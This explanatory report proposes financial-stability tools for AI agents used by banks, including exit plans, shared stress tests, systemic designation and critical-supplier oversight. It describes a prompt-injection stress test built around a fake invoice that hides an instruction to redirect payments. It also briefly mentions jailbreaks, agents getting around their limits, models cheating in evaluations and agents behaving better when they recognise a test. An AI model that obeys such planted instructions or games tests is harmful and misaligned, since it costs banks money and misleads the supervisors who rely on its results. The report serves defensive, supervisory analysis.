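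If the agent had only halved the time per alert, the bank would have kept more investigators and the backlog would be about 12,000 alerts. The more useful an agent is, the more disruptive it is to lose, because the bank has let go of the people who could do its work. Keeping investigators in reserve would give up part of the saving. The bank could instead ask its remaining staff to work a few days a year without the agent, which would preserve their skills and show how many alerts they can handle. It could also agree in advance which alerts to investigate first. A second supplier would help if this bank alone had to leave the first one, but it might not have enough computing power to serve every customer of a withdrawn model at once.

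The cost to users is a reason both to prepare for withdrawal and to be cautious about ordering it. Suppose turning off a model costs its users $20 million a day, and leaving it on risks a $2 billion disaster. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of that disaster is above 1% a day. Officials will rarely know the chance that precisely, and they will be under pressure both to withdraw the model and to leave it on.

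Restricting an agent with several tools to reading records and drafting recommendations is often a less disruptive first step than turning it off. The bank would keep most of the agent's benefit while investigators looked for the fault. But if the agent has already found a way around its limits, the bank should turn it off and accept the backlog.

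## Stress tests and the designation of systemically important firms

An exit plan helps a bank that loses one supplier, but it helps much less if every bank loses the same supplier on the same day or if one faulty model causes errors at all of them at once. Bank supervisors use stress tests to look for such shared weaknesses, and they place stricter requirements on the firms whose failure would spread furthest. Both tools could work for AI agents, but no regulator appears to have stress-tested agents across several firms by early December 2026. Regulators have designated cloud companies as critical to finance, but they have not designated any company whose main business is developing AI models.

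### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve tests large American banks against a hypothetical severe recession. It sets a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other figures, and applies the same path to every bank. It then uses models to estimate what each bank would earn and lose.

The bank in the capital example has $10 of Treasury bonds, $20 of mortgages, $70 of company loans and $6.40 of common equity, which is 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose that in the recession the mortgages lose 3% of their value and the company loans lose 5%, a total of $4.10. The bank earns $1.70 from its ordinary business over the same period, so its equity falls by $2.40, to $4.00. Its capital ratio drops from 8% to 5%, which is still above the 4.5% minimum.

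The test result then sets the bank's requirement. Large American banks have a "stress capital buffer" instead of the fixed conservation buffer of 2.5%. It equals the fall in the ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If this bank plans to pay 20 cents in dividends, its buffer is 3.25% and its total requirement is 7.75%, just below the 8% it has. If the company loans had lost 7% in the test, the requirement would have been 9.5%. The bank would then have been $1.20 short and would have faced limits on dividends and bonuses until it made up the difference.

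In the hypothetical recession used for the Fed's 2025 stress test, unemployment peaked at 10% and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks together lost more than $550 billion, and their combined capital ratio fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. Because all of them faced the same recession, the Fed could add up their losses and see how the whole group would cope.

A stress test only covers the dangers in its scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed before it was due to enter the Fed's stress-testing program. The program might not have caught its problem, because the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, and rising rates ruined the bank. Banks can also adapt to a test they can predict. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models, which would let outsiders find mistakes but could also help banks pick the assets for which the models project the smallest losses.

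### What capability tests and red-teaming lack

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a company's network or help someone make a pathogen. These tests and red-teaming, in which people or software attack a model, are useful, but neither serves the same purpose as a bank stress test.

| Feature | Bank stress test | Dangerous-capability test | Red-teaming |
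|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The same recession for every bank | Tasks that vary between developers | Whatever the attackers try |
| Result | Dollars lost and capital left | Share of tasks completed, or a comparison with experts | Attacks that worked |
| Passing level | A published minimum ratio | A threshold the developer usually sets for itself | None agreed |
| Consequence | A formula sets the bank's buffer | The developer decides, under its own safety framework | The developer decides what to fix |
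| View of the whole system | Supervisors add up the results | Rare | Rare |

A common scenario would be fairly easy to arrange. Gray Swan already runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, and METR asked four developers the same question about runaway agents. An automatic consequence tied to the results would mainly require a law. A developer whose model cheats in most of Gray Swan's runs currently faces only bad publicity.

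The hardest part of adapting stress tests to AI agents is finding a shared unit of loss. Dollars work for banks because a mortgage default and a bad company loan both reduce the same capital. There is no obvious way to add an agent's 30% success rate at hacking to its 5% success rate at giving advice on pathogens, and neither figure measures how much harm would follow. For agents that banks use, however, supervisors could measure some losses in dollars.

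### A stress test for agents

Suppose five banks use agents that all run on the same model to pay suppliers' invoices. A supervisor writes a fake invoice with a hidden instruction to send future payments to a new account. Each bank sets up its agent, with the usual instructions and limits, in a copy of its payment system that cannot move real money. All five agents receive the invoice in the same hour.

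The testers record how much money would have left each bank, how long staff took to stop the agent, and at how many banks the trick worked. If a bank lets its agents send up to $2 million an hour and staff need three hours to notice and stop them, it could lose $6 million. If the trick works at all five banks and each loses that much, the total is $30 million.

Testing one bank at a time would miss the main danger, which is that many banks' agents fail together. Suppose a new trick has a 5% chance of fooling the agent at each of five banks. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If they share a blind spot and always fail together, it is one in 20. The expected loss is $1.5 million either way, so a supervisor who looked only at averages could not distinguish the two cases. This example applies Borio's point about correlation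 between banks to software.

Failing the test could also automatically lower the limit on a bank's agents. For example, a supervisor might require that no bank lose more than $2 million in the scenario. A bank that takes three hours to react would have to cut its agents' limit to about $670,000 an hour, while a bank that could react within one hour could keep its limit of $2 million an hour. Neither bank would need to know why the trick worked on the model, so the model's opacity is a minor obstacle here.

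The generality of agents is a bigger problem, because a fake invoice tests only one of the many things an agent might read. A bank could block that trick and still be vulnerable to others. Supervisors would need a large stock of scenarios and would have to keep most of them secret. Some harms, such as leaked customer files, have no agreed dollar value, so testers would have to count them separately. An agent that recognizes the test might also behave better than it would in real use, though this is less of a problem if the supervisor includes the invoice in a day's ordinary work.

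Supervisors could run a similar test by giving five developers the same newly discovered jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, and timing how long each takes to block it. This would test Mehta's worry about jailbreaks that spread faster than any developer's review.

### What regulators and researchers have tried

The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. In April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one for AI alone (Breeden 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank was instead working out a range of economic outcomes from AI and adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also published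 two "severe-but-plausible" scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology.

*Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that by October the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise. Such an exercise examines how banks, insurers and investment funds affect one another, whereas an ordinary stress test examines each separately. The article relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the Bank had made no decision.

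The Bank's current exercise concerns private markets. The only AI disruption it includes is a fall in the value of AI companies and slower development of the technology. A bank that holds few technology shares could do well in that test even if its AI payment agents would pay fake invoices.

Researchers have come closer to testing how agents behave. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, using language models in place of people. Herding here means ignoring your own information to copy other traders. In the original, 32 finance professionals each received a private hint about what an asset was worth, saw the earlier trades, and decided whether to trade. The new version had 32 simulated traders, and each trader's decision was the average response of four models, according to Lee (2026).

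| Measure | Professionals | AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the trader's own information | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored it because of other people's trades | About 20% | 0–9% |

When the AI traders ignored their own hint, they traded against the crowd. They remained reluctant to herd even when the researchers told them how to maximize profit, which sometimes means following others. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

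The main worry about agents that share a model is that they may make the same trades without copying each other, as when two of them read the same news and both sell. The experiment's result is reassuring about copying, but the experiment could not detect this other problem because it averaged four models from three companies and gave the traders separate hints. Hansen and Lee state that they left the dangers of a single dominant model to others. The models they used are also far behind those on sale in late 2026.

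The professionals' hints had come in neutral colors. When the researchers used green for good news and red for bad news, the models traded much as before. When they swapped the colors, the models made very few rational decisions. Since the figures are averages over several companies' models, the swap probably misled most of them. A bank that splits its work between two suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects.

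BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a study under way that the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have joined, may answer the question more directly. It will build a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make decisions more or less alike. According to the project's summary sheet, they will also study how agents amplify a shock and whether outside intervention can change their behavior. The BIS launched the project in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results. Ouyang and Sui (2026) have built a similar market whose traders are all AI agents, to study how individual habits add up to market-wide movements and whether anyone can control them.

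None of these projects tests agents at several real firms with the same manipulated input. They study investment decisions, where the danger is a fall in prices, and leave out payments, customer records and the controls each bank has built around its agents.

### How supervisors identify a systemic bank

A stress test shows what might go wrong across a group of firms. Designation picks out the firms where it would do the most damage. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks in five categories, each worth a fifth of the total:

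- size
- interconnection, or how much the bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments
- complexity
- activity across borders

A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks. Suppose a bank has 3% of the total for size, 2% for interconnection, 4% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 1% for cross-border activity. Its average is 2.4%. Any bank that averages 1.3% or more counts as systemically important, and a bank at 2.4% needs extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge is 1% for the lowest group, and the highest in use is well above that, so a bank has a reason to become less important.

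The first three categories transfer to a company that supplies AI models to banks, though what supervisors would measure is different.

| Category | What to measure for a model supplier | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The share of banks' important work that runs on its models | Unclear, because nobody publishes the figure for each supplier |
| Interconnection | The number of firms that use its models, directly or inside other companies' products | High for the leading developers |
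| Substitutability | How quickly customers could validate a rival model, and whether rivals have the computing power to serve them | Fairly easy for one bank, hard for all of them at once |

Total revenue would be a poor measure of size, because a developer could earn billions from programmers and matter little to banks. Counting direct contracts would underestimate interconnection. A bank that buys its agent from FIS also depends on Anthropic, as does every other customer of that agent, but the count would include only FIS.

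The Bank of England and the FCA run a survey of AI every two years. In the 2024 survey, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. By that measure, models were less concentrated than cloud computing. But many model developers rent their computers from the same few cloud companies, so two banks that use different models may still share a point of failure.

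Mehta proposes a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for developers whose failure or compromise would have wide consequences. He would judge a developer by its models' capabilities, its computing power and how many other products depend on it. The whole company would then face more testing and restrictions, regardless of how any one model scored. Mehta admits that such schemes change with politics. American regulators tightened their rules for designating financial firms in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse the change.

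### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a legal category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level and may argue that the model is safe enough to exclude. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for instance because of its abilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

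Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply.

A bank is systemically important because of its position among other firms, while an AI model usually enters the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category because of how much computing went into training it. A smaller model that ran the payments of every bank in Europe would therefore be left out unless the Commission designated it, even though a very large model that nobody used would be included. The number of users would be a better guide to correlated failure than computing power, but the Act uses it only as a supplementary criterion.

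The duties have a similar gap, because each developer tests its own model and the Act does not require a common scenario that would let the Commission add up the results.

### Critical suppliers to finance

Europe and Britain have separate rules for companies that supply technology to financial firms, and these rules are closer to bank designation. European supervisors designated 19 critical suppliers in November 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which also requires banks to write exit plans. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. The list also includes FIS, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

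European supervisors can demand documents from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a company ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using its service.

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". The first four, designated from July 13, 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three providers of payment or trading technology: Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury Committee had asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the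 end of 2026. Weeks before that deadline, the list included the cloud providers but no stand-alone AI developer. Breeden had told the Committee that an AI supplier could qualify if a failure of its service would threaten financial stability.

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the nine companies. They can set and enforce rules, gather information and investigate, as HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that the companies must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, especially during major incidents. The companies may have to pay for this oversight, and regulators are seeking views until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators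 seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The British regime's powers cover only the resilience of services that finance depends on. Regulators could ask Google how it would restore a failed service, and could ask about its Gemini models if banks' critical work relied on them. The regime would need a broader idea of disruption to deal with a model that stays online but gives every bank the same bad advice.

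Banks know little about the AI systems they buy. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35% two years earlier (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of externally supplied systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. To oversee the supplied systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. An official with the right to question suppliers could learn things that no single customer can.

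### Do shared models fail together?

Shared suppliers cause shared outages. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services interrupted online banking at Lloyds and disrupted many other British organizations. An AI service that runs on the same computers can fail in the same way, and such outages are reason enough to plan for it.

The danger that firms will make the same mistakes is more contested. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) argues that the AI market tends to concentrate in a few large vendors because computing power, skilled staff and data are scarce and favor companies that are already big. Financial firms would then rely on similar models, buy and sell at similar times, and make booms and busts worse. A regulator that used the same model might not notice its weakness until a crisis had started.

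This could happen even if every agent worked properly and did what its owner wanted. Suppose a million customers let agents move their savings to the safest bank. If the agents all read the same worrying report about one bank and judged it in the same way, they could empty its accounts within minutes. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, using telephones and laptops, took about a day. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and leave less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

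The evidence that this is happening is still thin. In October 2025 a member of that committee, Jonathan Hall, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned that trading agents might collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*), but the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important work limited. In the 2026 survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Those figures count every firm with at least one such agent, even if it handles very little money.

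Banks also give the same model different instructions, data and limits, which should make its copies behave less alike, though nobody has measured by how much. In Gong's theoretical model, the danger depends on how varied the agents are, how tightly their decisions are tied to trades, how concentrated their suppliers are and how well supervisors can observe them. The paper's data show how share prices react to news about AI agents, and Gong acknowledges that they do not validate the model.

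According to Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, so if supervisors wait for clear proof that shared models cause crises, the first proof might be a crisis. However, limiting each model's share of the market now would force some banks to use worse models because of a danger that nobody has measured. Supervisors could begin to gather the missing evidence by listing which models banks' critical services depend on and running the invoice test on a few of them, which would cost little.

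### Would designation help the largest companies?

Critics of designation argue that it rewards the firms it is meant to restrain. If investors believe that a government will rescue any bank on an official list, they lend to those banks at lower rates, and the banks grow. A designated AI developer might attract customers who see the label as a mark of quality, or lenders who assume the government would not let it fail. If the same duties later spread to smaller rivals, the cost of compliance could also keep them out of the market.

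Buyers may mistake designation for authorization, although the FCA says the two are different. Form3's chief legal officer publicly welcomed the regime and, in the same statement, described how the company spreads its payment service across several clouds. A bank choosing between Form3 and an undesignated rival might well find that reassuring.

In the United States, however, some firms have fought to escape designation. After the 2008 crisis, regulators designated the insurer MetLife and the lender GE Capital, among others, as systemically important. MetLife went to court and had its designation overturned in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its business and persuaded regulators to remove its designation the same year. Neither company would have fought so hard if the benefits of designation had outweighed the burden of the rules that came with it.

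A supplier can be systemically important without being designated. If most banks depended on one supplier's agents, a government would be tempted to rescue it even if it had not been designated, and would know less about it when deciding. Regulators can weaken the expectation of a rescue by making duties heavier as a supplier grows and by protecting the service instead of its owners, as a living will does. They could also require suppliers to make it easy for customers to move their instructions, records and test results to a rival, which would reduce a supplier's systemic importance and help its competitors.
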